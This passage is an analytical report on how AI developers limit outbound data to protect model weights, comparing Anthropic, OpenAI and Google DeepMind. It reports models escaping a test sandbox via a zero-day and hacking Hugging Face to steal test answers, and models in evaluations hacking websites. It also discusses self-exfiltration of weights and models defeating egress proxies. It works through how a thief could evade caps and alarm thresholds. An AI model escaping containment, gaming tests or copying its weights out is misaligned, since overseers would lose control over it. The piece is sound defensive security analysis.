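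Weight security also matters because a model might copy its own weights out and run beyond its developer's control. A limit on outbound traffic would slow a model as much as a human thief using the same connection. The August report's table of contents lists weight security first among the "blocking interventions" in Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic argued that it would probably prevent or contain the harm from a model's escape. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future attempts.

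Mowshowitz also wrote that models in Anthropic's evaluations had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and that in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. The episode shows that Anthropic can overlook an open route to the internet, and an egress limit protects only the routes it covers. It doesn't show that anyone could have taken weights, because these were test environments.

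### The roadmap's security goals

The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic sets public goals and reports its progress. The goals are not hard commitments, though the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to meet them.

As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic's main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic doesn't mention egress limits in its summary of this goal or in its log of updates. In October it added platform security and physical security at data centers to the goal, because it is running more models directly on physical servers and building more of its own data centers. Having its own data centers could make a stricter egress limit easier to install, because Anthropic would control the outbound cable and the equipment on it, which belong to the provider in a cloud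 data center.

The roadmap also includes two "moonshot" projects, which explore unusual ways to defend against the world's best-resourced attackers. One tests how Anthropic's work would change under extreme security, including air-gapped operation. The company had said in 2025 that its egress controls might eventually lead to air-gapping. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on its main security goal. It also said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

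In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly completed the first phase. It had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure how much they reduced productivity, though it had not focused on matching physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It planned to deploy systems that run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic has not said whether it will limit how much data these systems can send out.

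The second project, inference verification, checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic has a prototype running on live traffic. It also now cryptographically signs all its internal token traffic, and the signing has already caught one rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic's stated aim is to be sure that nobody has tampered with the outputs, but the same kind of check could also help against a thief who hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. A bandwidth limit alone handles that kind of theft poorly.

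### What an assessor would need to know

These documents give outsiders little information for judging an egress limit. The table lists the main facts they would need and what Anthropic has made public about each.

| Fact | What is public |
|---|---|
| The limit itself | No figure, either for the rate or for total volume |
| The boundary, and whether the limit applies to all traffic combined | "Sensitive environments"; nothing on whether Anthropic adds up traffic across them |
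| Enforcement in hardware or software | "Network-level", which could mean either |
| Exceptions, including approved transfers of weights | In 2025 Anthropic was reducing exceptions to its security controls in general; it has not said whether egress limits have any |
| Copies on cloud partners' systems | A general statement that ASL-3 protections apply in all deployment environments; nothing specific to egress |
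| Test results | None for egress |
| Time from an alert to a block | None |

The gap on cloud partners affects Anthropic's most important models. In February, Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as directly. Approved transfers also matter because Anthropic has to move full copies of the weights to wherever the model runs, so it must have some exception or separate route for those copies.

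A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing facts. Suppose a developer has 2 TB of weights, a thief needs 200 GB of them, and the developer limits egress to 10 GB a day. The last column assumes the developer notices the theft and cuts the connection after six hours.

| Arrangement | Time to take 200 GB | Data lost in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on all traffic combined, with no exceptions | 20 days | 2.5 GB |
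| The same limit applied separately to 20 environments, each with a copy | 1 day | 50 GB |
| One combined limit, but an exempt route that carries 1 gigabit per second | 27 minutes | All 200 GB |
| One combined limit, but a partner's copy on an unlimited 10-gigabit link | Under 3 minutes | All 200 GB |

The developer could use Anthropic's wording for any of these arrangements, since each limits how fast data leaves some sensitive environments. The thief would still have to break into all 20 environments under the second arrangement, but would need to find only one weak point under the third or fourth.

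Slow detection weakens even the best arrangement. An incident in the August report gives some idea of the delays involved, although it was unrelated to egress. According to the blog post on the report, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a software flaw to get an access key in April 2026. The key let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed any weights. In two weeks under the first arrangement, a thief could take 140 GB, or 70% of what they need. Anthropic's egress monitoring may well be faster than this, since it is designed to catch unusual outbound traffic, but the company has published no detection times for it.

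### Should Anthropic publish more?

Anthropic argues that disclosing details could help attackers. Its policy allows it to redact information that someone could exploit to cause harm, and it gives a similar reason for redacting the roadmap. RAND also treats details of this kind as sensitive in its SL4.

The argument is strong when a control depends on detection. A thief who knows that an alarm goes off at 50 GB a day can send 40 GB a day and have 200 GB in five days. Without that knowledge, they have to guess the limit, and guessing too high may expose them. A list of exceptions would help the thief even more, because it would show which route to take.

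Secrecy matters less for a hard cap than for detection thresholds. An attacker who learns that a cable can carry only 1 GB a day still can't send more, though knowing the limit might help them plan, perhaps by leading them to bribe someone or steal a drive instead. The controls Anthropic described in 2025 relied mostly on detection, so it had good reason to withhold its thresholds. It would have less reason for secrecy if it moved to a low, fixed limit.

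One argument for disclosure is that a company can be wrong about its own safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) called this the most serious item in the August report. About 50,000 people had access, according to the blog post on the report, and the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the records of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The company appears not to have known about the gap for most of that time, so its descriptions of the safeguards were incomplete even if written in good faith. A company could also be unaware of an exempt or misconfigured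 outbound route.

Disclosure would also help other developers. Anthropic says it hopes they will learn from its roadmap, but they can't copy a limit that it describes in one sentence. Secrecy also makes one of Anthropic's own promises hard to apply. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard is much better than its own and Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost. The commitment applies only if there is "strong evidence" that the competitor has put the safeguard in place, which Anthropic is unlikely to get if every developer keeps its egress limits secret.

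Anthropic could say at little risk whether the limit applies to all traffic combined, whether cloud partners have one, and when someone last tried to get a large file past it. It could also give a minimum time for a theft, such as "at least 30 days to copy a tenth of the weights", without revealing the thresholds that trigger an alarm. These facts would help attackers mainly if they revealed weaknesses, so a developer with weaknesses to hide has the most reason to stay silent, though others may also refuse to comment as a general rule.

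A general reluctance to publish bad news doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's silence about egress. Mowshowitz, who is critical of much of the August report, thought it contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to disclose.

### Who sees the redacted versions

Anthropic can let a limited group of people see what it withholds from the public. Since July 2026, its policy has required it to share the full text of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions with all staff who have regular clearance. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had to receive the full text. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the report. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap.

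Employees who think the public version is misleading can report it, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. This is a useful check, but only if some of the employees who read the public version know how the egress limits are set up in practice.

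Employees with access to the full February report probably see the same single sentence on egress as the public, unless there is more in another section or in an appendix that Anthropic withheld entirely. The public entry has no redaction mark, and when Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose the existence of every redaction, it said that the February report already did so. The full August report may contain more about egress if it is one of the six controls with redacted caveats.

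The policy also provides for external review. A reviewer receives the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require, and is asked to publish comments within 30 days. The comments cover the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and whether the public redactions are reasonable. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

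This process could allow an outsider to judge the egress limits without Anthropic publishing them. Reviewers assess a report and can ask questions about it, but the policy doesn't give them a right to inspect or test Anthropic's network. They must also be experts in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, which is a different skill from network security. Since July, however, Anthropic has been able to send different sections to different reviewers, so it could give the security appendix to a security specialist.

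There is no known published review of the egress controls. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the February report's section on automated research, but not the appendix on weight security. The review does show that confidential access can work. METR says it saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and the August Risk Report.

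Full external review is compulsory only if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and is redacted so heavily that readers of the public version cannot meaningfully judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz and The Next Web both noted that it had not done so for the August report. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. If Anthropic redacts it heavily, it will probably have to submit the whole report for review, including the part on weight security.

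Williams and Freund welcomed the Risk Reports and the roadmap as gains in transparency, but noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic has since embedded outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The evaluators have "employee-like access" to its models, but that alone would not let them examine the network equipment that limits outbound traffic. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on what access embedded evaluators need and how to protect their independence.

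## Have other developers adopted comparable limits?

No AI developer other than Anthropic is known to have published a limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights. OpenAI comes closest, saying that it limits the rate of access to unreleased weights, but it does not specify whether the limit applies to requests or bytes. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's security levels but does not mention a limit on outbound data. Either company could have a confidential limit.

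A measure is comparable to Anthropic's egress controls only if it limits the volume or rate of data leaving the protected systems. Deny-by-default egress rules are not comparable because they restrict only where data can go. Taking a machine offline cuts its outbound traffic to zero, which is stricter than a cap, but the machine can no longer answer customers over the internet. Monitoring is comparable only if it measures volume and something cuts off the traffic when the volume is too high.

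Limits on customers' queries, which target misuse of the service, also fail this test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy that ties safeguards to model capabilities, lists rate limits among the access conditions that OpenAI could vary by user.

### OpenAI's approved destinations

OpenAI described deny-by-default egress in June 2024, almost a year before Anthropic announced its bandwidth controls. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a research environment that allowed outbound traffic only to internet destinations on an approved list. OpenAI kept the list short by using private links to cloud services, including the storage that held the weights. Staff needed approval from several people to access that storage.

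A short list of allowed destinations gives a thief fewer routes, but it doesn't limit how much data can leave by each one. If the list includes a code-sharing site because researchers download software from it, a thief with an account there might be able to upload the weights, and a rule that checks only the destination would let the whole terabyte through. A volume limit would slow the theft even though the site is on the list.

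OpenAI said it also had a "mosaic" of detection controls whose details it was withholding. These might have included alarms for unusual outbound volume. OpenAI's internal red team and an outside consultancy tested the environment, but the company didn't publish their findings. It also said that research sometimes required exceptions to its security rules, which it offset with other controls. The post covered the research environment, not the servers that handle customer requests.

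In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, reported that the company had tightened its security further. Other outlets described the report's contents slightly differently. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, lists both a deny-by-default policy for external connections and a separate group of computers that never connect to the internet and hold the company's most sensitive technology. SiliconANGLE (2025) also reports that OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models* describes a single measure to protect weights, which keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves internet access.

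The difference matters because a system that can go online with approval can leak a whole weights file once connected, while a permanently isolated one can't leak it over the internet. These accounts don't make clear which weights, if any, OpenAI moved to isolated machines. The copies that answer ChatGPT users can't be among them, since those servers need some way to send answers out.

By July 2025, OpenAI's deny-by-default policy had been public for a year, so the newspaper's sources may have been describing a stricter or wider version. According to McKay, the changes began in the summer of 2024 and sped up in January 2025, after DeepSeek released a model that OpenAI suspected had been copied from its own. The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a specific incident.

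Egress controls would have done little to stop the distillation that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of, because distillation uses a model's answers and doesn't require its weights. A billion tokens of answers, at roughly 4 bytes each, come to only 4 GB, and they leave by the same route as other customers' answers. To stop distillation, a developer has to spot suspicious accounts or restrict what users can ask.

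### What OpenAI's "rate limited" access might mean

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) states that access to the interfaces through which authorised staff reach unreleased model parameters is "rate limited". This sentence is the nearest thing to a volume limit in OpenAI's published policies. OpenAI also restricts who can use these interfaces, monitors that access and reviews it regularly.

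OpenAI doesn't say what the rate measures. If it counts requests, the limit protects the weights only if OpenAI also limits the size of each reply. At 60 requests an hour, a thief would need about 19 years to collect 1 TB if each reply were limited to 100 KB, but 100 minutes if each reply could contain 10 GB. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the limit applies to each person separately or to everyone combined.

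OpenAI's sentence may refer to a limit on output. OpenAI wrote the framework partly to meet the EU's code of practice, which gives output rate limiting as an example of how to harden interfaces to unreleased weights, and the sentence is in an entry on the same subject. If OpenAI does limit output, the limit is comparable to RAND's optional cap at SL3, at least for staff who use the approved interfaces. An attacker who got into the underlying storage might bypass those interfaces.

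This sentence also has more legal force than a similar one in a blog post, because OpenAI designates the document as its framework under California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow what they publish. If OpenAI removed all rate limits from these interfaces without changing the text, it could face a penalty. Loosening the limits would be much harder to challenge, because the framework doesn't specify a number for them.

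In the same framework's entry on insider threats, OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes (isolated environments) with "restricted egress by default". This probably refers to limits on where the sandboxes can connect, although OpenAI doesn't explain the phrase. Other entries cover encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs. The list doesn't include an explicit volume cap, but OpenAI describes it as non-exhaustive, so the company may still have one.

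The older *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, is less specific about outbound data. For models rated "High" in a dangerous capability, OpenAI requires layered defences, including network segmentation, isolated workloads and encryption. It also requires regular checks by outside auditors. OpenAI aligns its practices with several general security standards, including NIST SP 800-53, which doesn't require a fixed cap on outbound data. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks cites a RAND level.

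OpenAI may also have to protect copies of its weights abroad. It works with governments that want to build AI infrastructure through its OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI's security paper for the programme promises hardware-backed security, strong cryptography and continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models. The paper mentions neither an egress limit nor a RAND level. OpenAI does say that some advanced models may carry risks incompatible with certain deployment environments, and that it will assess the risk of each deployment beforehand. Keeping a model's weights out of a poorly protected site would be safer than any egress cap there.

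### Security for OpenAI's "Critical" models

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" in cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Anyone who stole Astra's weights could use these abilities without OpenAI's monitoring, so the model is a strong candidate for a strict limit on outbound bandwidth.

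OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires additional security controls during a Critical model's development, not just before its release, but it doesn't list them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had pledged to "halt further development" until it had specified suitable standards, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*.

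OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) listed stricter controls, including restricted network access, stronger protection and encryption for weights, and more monitoring. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still described revising OpenAI's framework as future work.

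OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives the fullest public description of Astra's security. OpenAI says it combines access controls, "egress restrictions" and monitoring, including "dedicated detections and controls" against the exfiltration of weights. Either phrase could cover a volume limit, but the section on security controls doesn't mention one. OpenAI describes its account of the safeguards as a public summary of an internal report containing details that might help attackers.

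OpenAI also encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. A thief who copies an encrypted file without the key gets nothing usable, no matter how fast the connection is. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an intruder there may be able to copy the decrypted weights. An outbound bandwidth limit would still help in that case by slowing the transfer.

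Much of OpenAI's work in August dealt with a different danger. Nolan reports that in July, two OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, which OpenAI says was not Astra. The models used a zero-day vulnerability to reach the internet, then hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

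A volume limit would probably not have prevented this, because an attacker can send thousands of commands in a few megabytes, well below even a limit of 1 GB a day. OpenAI instead concentrated on whether its research systems could connect to the internet at all. OpenAI says it designed the new controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service would not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. RAND's independent security layers follow the same principle.

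The July incident, in which models found a way around a restriction on where they could connect, is still relevant to protecting model weights. If an intruder with access to the weights had found a similar opening, the failed restriction would not have slowed the transfer, but a separate hardware cap on bandwidth further along the route might have.

OpenAI has since tested how well its models can defeat software of this kind. In an internal test called Sandbox Bench, it gave them the source code for components inspired by those in its own systems. Three of the 22 targets were egress proxies, servers between a protected system and the internet that decide which outbound connections to allow. OpenAI reports that Astra defeated one of the three and GPT-5.6 Sol defeated none. It says that its security doesn't depend on these components alone, because other barriers stand behind them. Three targets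 are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result supports RAND's preference for enforcing caps in simple hardware, which gives an attacker much less code to exploit.

OpenAI has been more open about how quickly it expects to react when its monitors flag a model. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In that hour, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could carry 4.5 TB, but a rate limit equivalent to 10 GB a day would let only about 0.4 GB out.

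These monitors check a model's reasoning and actions, so the response times apply to a model that tries to copy its own weights, not to a person stealing them. OpenAI may have faster alarms for bulk transfers. Without a faster alarm or a limit on outbound bandwidth, though, a response within an hour would be too late to stop the weights of an ordinary-sized model from being copied out.

Some critics thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. Several told Nolan that the models involved in the July incident already seemed to meet the Critical definition, although one acknowledged that the definition's wording left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about this. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident and held back a larger training run until 28 August. This shows that OpenAI was willing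 to delay work for security, but not that it limited how much data could leave its systems.

### How Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels

Google DeepMind added recommended security levels to its safety framework in February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said the levels would help identify where the strongest efforts against exfiltration were needed. The security levels apply to models that reach "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

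Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, raised the security recommendation to "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, explains that this level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND's SL2 has no outbound bandwidth cap and its SL3 makes one optional, so Google could meet its recommendation without one.

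Google has recommended stronger security for models that could automate AI research. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0, from September 2025, reserved Security Level 4 for models able to fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI. If that level includes everything in RAND's SL4, it includes a hardware cap on egress bandwidth, but Google may have adopted the level's name without adopting every measure in it.

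Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also allows the company to continue developing or deploying a model without reaching the recommended security level if it judges the existing security adequate in some other way. One example is security that matches or exceeds what protects other models with similar capabilities or risks. Google may also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

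To rely on a comparison with other models, Google would have to at least match a competitor's strict outbound limit, but if competitors had weak limits, Google could match those and still judge its security adequate. Outsiders can't check such a comparison for egress because no developer publishes the size of its limit.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it sets more conditions. It must first confirm what has happened, judge that lowering its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

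Both policies reflect a limit on what one company can achieve. If criminals can easily steal an equally capable model elsewhere, even an excellent cap at Google does much less to keep that capability from them. Google DeepMind likewise says that some of its safeguards are most effective when the whole industry adopts them. A cap would still protect Google's own investment, and it would matter more if Google's model were well ahead of the others.

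The framework recommends a level of security for models that reach a given capability, but it doesn't report which controls Google has installed. Google says it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches that capability, based on the threats at the time. Even Google's claim in mid-2025 to have implemented SL2 doesn't establish that it had an outbound limit.

The framework has a clear advantage for weight protection because it requires adequate security while a dangerous model is still internal, when a thief could already copy it. For models that people could misuse, Google's security condition applies to further development as well as external release, while its deployment safeguards apply only to external release. Google also subjects its security infrastructure to penetration tests. However, as the outside commentary notes, the framework relies on the company's own judgment,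 with limited external accountability.

### Other developers and open weights

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA have also published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes all five in its comparison of 12 developers. None of the five is known to have disclosed a limit on how much data can leave the systems that hold its weights.

Microsoft and Amazon also host other companies' models. Both offer Claude on their cloud platforms, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it had built its research environment on Microsoft's platform. A developer that wanted a hardware cap in a rented data center would need the provider to install or allow it. The providers' own egress practices could therefore affect the security of Anthropic's or OpenAI's weights.

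Some developers, such as DeepSeek with its V4 models, release their weights publicly and so have little need for an outbound limit to prevent theft. A cap on the server that distributes the weights would only obstruct the release. A limit could still protect a model before its release, or one that DeepSeek decided to keep private, but DeepSeek is not known to have published a volume limit for such models.

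A developer therefore has to decide whether to release a model's weights before it decides anything about egress. If it concludes that the model is safe to publish, theft adds little danger, but otherwise the weights need protection for as long as the model remains dangerous. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment of risks and safeguards, even for a model it has already deployed.

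### Comparison by developer

"Not disclosed" in the table means the developer's published security documents don't mention the item. "None known" is weaker and means only that no public statement has been found. Neither entry means the developer lacks the control.

| Developer | Volume limit stated | Related egress control stated | RAND level cited | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, without a figure | Blocks writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter | SL4, only in its recommendations for the industry | Risk Report and Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 |
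| OpenAI | Not disclosed; access to unreleased weights is "rate limited", with no unit | Deny-by-default egress for research; egress restrictions; detection of weight exfiltration | Not disclosed | OpenAI, June 2024; OpenAI, May 2026; OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | SL2 with additions for misuse; Security Level 4 for full automation of AI research, in version 3.0 | iTnews, on the September 2025 version; Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
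| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | None known | None known | None known | METR, 2025, for the existence of their policies |
| DeepSeek | None known | None known; V4 weights are public | None known | V4 model card, 2026 |

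## Can the limit be low enough while a model serves customers?

An outbound cap can't be lower than the volume of answers sent to customers. For a popular model, that volume is thousands of times the limit in RAND's SL4 example, based on rough public figures. Dividing the traffic between sites and compressing the answers narrow the gap a great deal, but these measures help mainly against an attacker who controls only part of the system.

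The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed sharply on this. Some said that limiting the output of systems with access to the weights was an incredibly useful way to prevent theft and would not significantly hinder legitimate use. Others said the limits were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. RAND doesn't say how many experts took each side or why, but later work contains good arguments for both.

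The case for a cap is that it works whatever the method of attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, a thief can't have taken more than 10 GB. A cap is also easy to check. Roy Rinberg, the paper's lead author, has argued that a cap should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or could be set by the width of a wire.

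One argument against is that the cap has to let through all the output customers are due, even at the busiest times and as the business grows. A cap that high may leave a thief plenty of bandwidth to steal the model's weights. With a lower cap, customers could lose service. If a daily allowance runs out at 6 p.m., they get no answers until midnight, and an attacker could cause this on purpose by flooding the service with requests. A company in that position would probably raise the cap.

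The two groups may also have had different systems in mind, since "systems with access to the weights" covers both research servers and servers that handle public requests. On a research server, a low cap can still let out more text than a person can read, so the optimists' claim is plausible for much of that work. For a public service, whether the cap can be low enough depends on how much data customers receive. The SL5 draft avoids this harder case by excluding public customers and using physical media for large transfers.

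### How much text leaves each day

Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day, or 365 TB a year. That is 7,300 times the 50 GB a year in RAND's SL4 example for a 1 TB model. A limit of 50 GB a year would allow only about 61,000 answers a day, if each were as long as Claude Opus's typical answer to a competition mathematics problem.

The 1 TB estimate has a weak basis. Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He assumed that each token took 2 bytes and that about half the tokens were output, and he guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much as OpenRouter. A trillion tokens at 2 bytes each come to 2 TB, not the 500 GB he used, so his assumptions give 4 TB a day. But he also thought that output was probably less than half. Another public guess based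 on OpenRouter's figures is that output is a tenth of the tokens, which would give 0.8 TB a day, close to his original estimate.

Other public figures give a similar range. The table converts them using the same 2 bytes per token, and assumes that output makes up a tenth of the tokens in the two figures that also count prompts.

| Public figure | Text sent out per day |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024: 100 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | About 0.27 TB |
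| OpenAI's service for software developers, October 2025: 8.6 trillion tokens a day | About 1.7 TB |
| Google, July 2025: about 1 quadrillion tokens a month | About 7 TB |

These figures cover different products and are all more than a year old. Google's monthly total had doubled in the two months before July 2025, so current volumes are probably much higher. The share of output is a guess, and the result scales with it. Even so, an estimate would have to be too high by a factor of thousands for a large public service to send only 50 GB a year.

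The figure of 2 bytes per token assumes that the developer sends each token as a compact code number. Ordinary English text takes about twice as much, and delivering it to customers can add far more. Many services send an answer a few words at a time, each piece in its own message, and the addressing information on a single internet packet takes at least 40 bytes. To stay at 2 bytes per token, a developer would have to remove this overhead inside the boundary, send many customers' tokens out together, and rebuild the messages outside.

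The estimates also leave out images, audio and video. Half an hour of speech at 32 kilobits per second is about 7 MB, the same amount of data as about 3,200 of those mathematics answers. A developer could avoid some of this traffic by sending only text across the boundary and having a less sensitive model outside convert it to speech. That is harder for images and video, because the valuable model may be the one that produces them.

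But some output tokens never need to leave the boundary. Models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and a developer can keep that reasoning inside. It can also send easy requests to a smaller model outside the boundary. In tests by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of a set of school mathematics problems unaided, against 98% for the much larger Opus 4.5. On harder competition problems the scores were 58% and 94%, so using a smaller model reduces egress less when customers choose the stronger model because they need it.

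### Dividing the traffic between data centers

The factor of 7,300 compares a whole company's output with a cap that, on the most natural reading of RAND's text, applies to one protected setup. A large developer serves customers from many data centers, and each can have its own cap. If ten sites split 1 TB a day equally, each sends 100 GB a day. That is still 730 times the cap in the SL4 example, but a thief who controls one site would need ten days, rather than one, to take 1 TB.

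The benefit is smaller against a thief who needs only a tenth of the file. They could take 100 GB in a day by using all the traffic from one site. If they controlled all ten sites and took a different part of the weights from each, they would need 2.4 hours. The benefit also shrinks as traffic grows. At the 7 TB a day estimated for Google, each of ten sites would send 700 GB a day, which is most of a 1 TB model.

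Real traffic is also uneven, so a site near many customers needs a higher cap than the average. If one site fails, the others have to take over its customers, so with ten sites, each would need about 11% spare capacity. A developer that wanted to keep these margins small would have to plan its capacity around the caps.

The developer would need 7,300 setups to bring each one down to 50 GB a year just by dividing the traffic among them. That is conceivable, because RAND allows a protected setup to be a single device, but the developer would have to isolate and guard thousands of separate setups. Reducing the traffic makes the task easier.

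### Compressing the answers

Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that developers compress answers before they cross the boundary. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how much the answers can be compressed. Two of the paper's five authors, Keri Warr and Nicholas Carlini, work at Anthropic. The paper cites Anthropic's egress controls as one reason for the research but doesn't say whether Anthropic compresses its own traffic this way.

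Their first method compresses answers without changing a word. A language model predicts each next token of an answer, and arithmetic coding gives shorter codes to tokens the model rated more likely. A computer outside the boundary runs an identical copy of the model to turn the codes back into text. The cap doesn't protect that copy, so it must be a model whose theft the developer could accept. The researchers used Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

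On conversations from LMSYS-Chat, a large collection of real chats with AI models, this reduced the text to 18% of its compact size. The researchers then trained small add-ons to Mistral-7B, each specialised in one topic, such as code or creative writing. With the right add-on, the text shrank to 9%. A system that chose the add-on from the customer's prompt alone picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the text still shrank to 10% because even the wrong add-on helped. On WildChat, a second collection of conversations, the text shrank to 17% without an add-on and 10% with the right one.

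These are the most useful results for a cap, because the customer gets exactly the answer the model wrote. The ratios depend on the text. Role-play compressed to 5% and general chat to 11%, and a developer whose customers mostly ask for unusual code or rare languages might do worse. The researchers trained and tested the add-ons on separate conversations from the same collections, so a developer would probably have to retrain its add-ons as its customers' requests changed.

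In the second method, Opus writes a full solution, then rewrites it as briefly as possible while keeping enough information to infer the right answer. On 90 competition mathematics problems, one such rewrite compressed to 3.9% of the original size, compared with 7.3% for an ordinary answer. The most compressible of ten rewrites compressed to 3.4%. The researchers found that choosing answers for compressibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but they didn't test whether readers found the short versions as clear. Someone who asks for an explanation or a letter may want the words that this method removes. The customer also has to wait for the full solution before the rewrite can begin.

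The third method sends only ten bits per problem, which is between 0.06% and 0.37% of a full Opus answer. Haiku attempts the problem outside the boundary and asks ten yes/no questions about its attempt, such as whether a particular step is correct. Opus answers each with a single bit, and Haiku revises its solution. The questions don't have to use the outbound allowance, because Opus's side can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce them or receive them over an inbound connection.

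The researchers report that, of the problems Haiku had got wrong and a stronger model had got right, this fixed 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The 72% comes from only 12 problems. But Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Using Opus's answers instead raised the success rate by at most nine percentage points on any test, and lowered it on two. Opus could also see the correct solutions when it answered, which it couldn't with a real customer. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small, inconsistent gains. Another test with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B gave similar results.

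The third method is therefore an interesting experiment but a poor basis for setting a cap. When it fails, the developer has to send the answer another way, and those answers soon make up most of the data sent. If ten bits were enough for half of all answers and the rest compressed to 9% of their original size, the average would still be about 4.5%.

The table applies the ratios to 1 TB of text a day. It assumes that the cap equals the whole company's compressed traffic and that a thief uses all the bandwidth the cap allows.

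| How answers leave | Cap per day | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 100 GB | Multiple of 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 TB | 1 day | 2.4 hours | 7,300 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 1,314 |
| With an add-on chosen from the prompt | 100 GB | 10 days | 1 day | 730 |
| Short rewrites | 39 GB | 26 days | 2.6 days | 285 |
| Ten yes/no answers, if they were always enough | 0.6–3.7 GB | 9 months to 4.6 years | 27–167 days | 4–27 |

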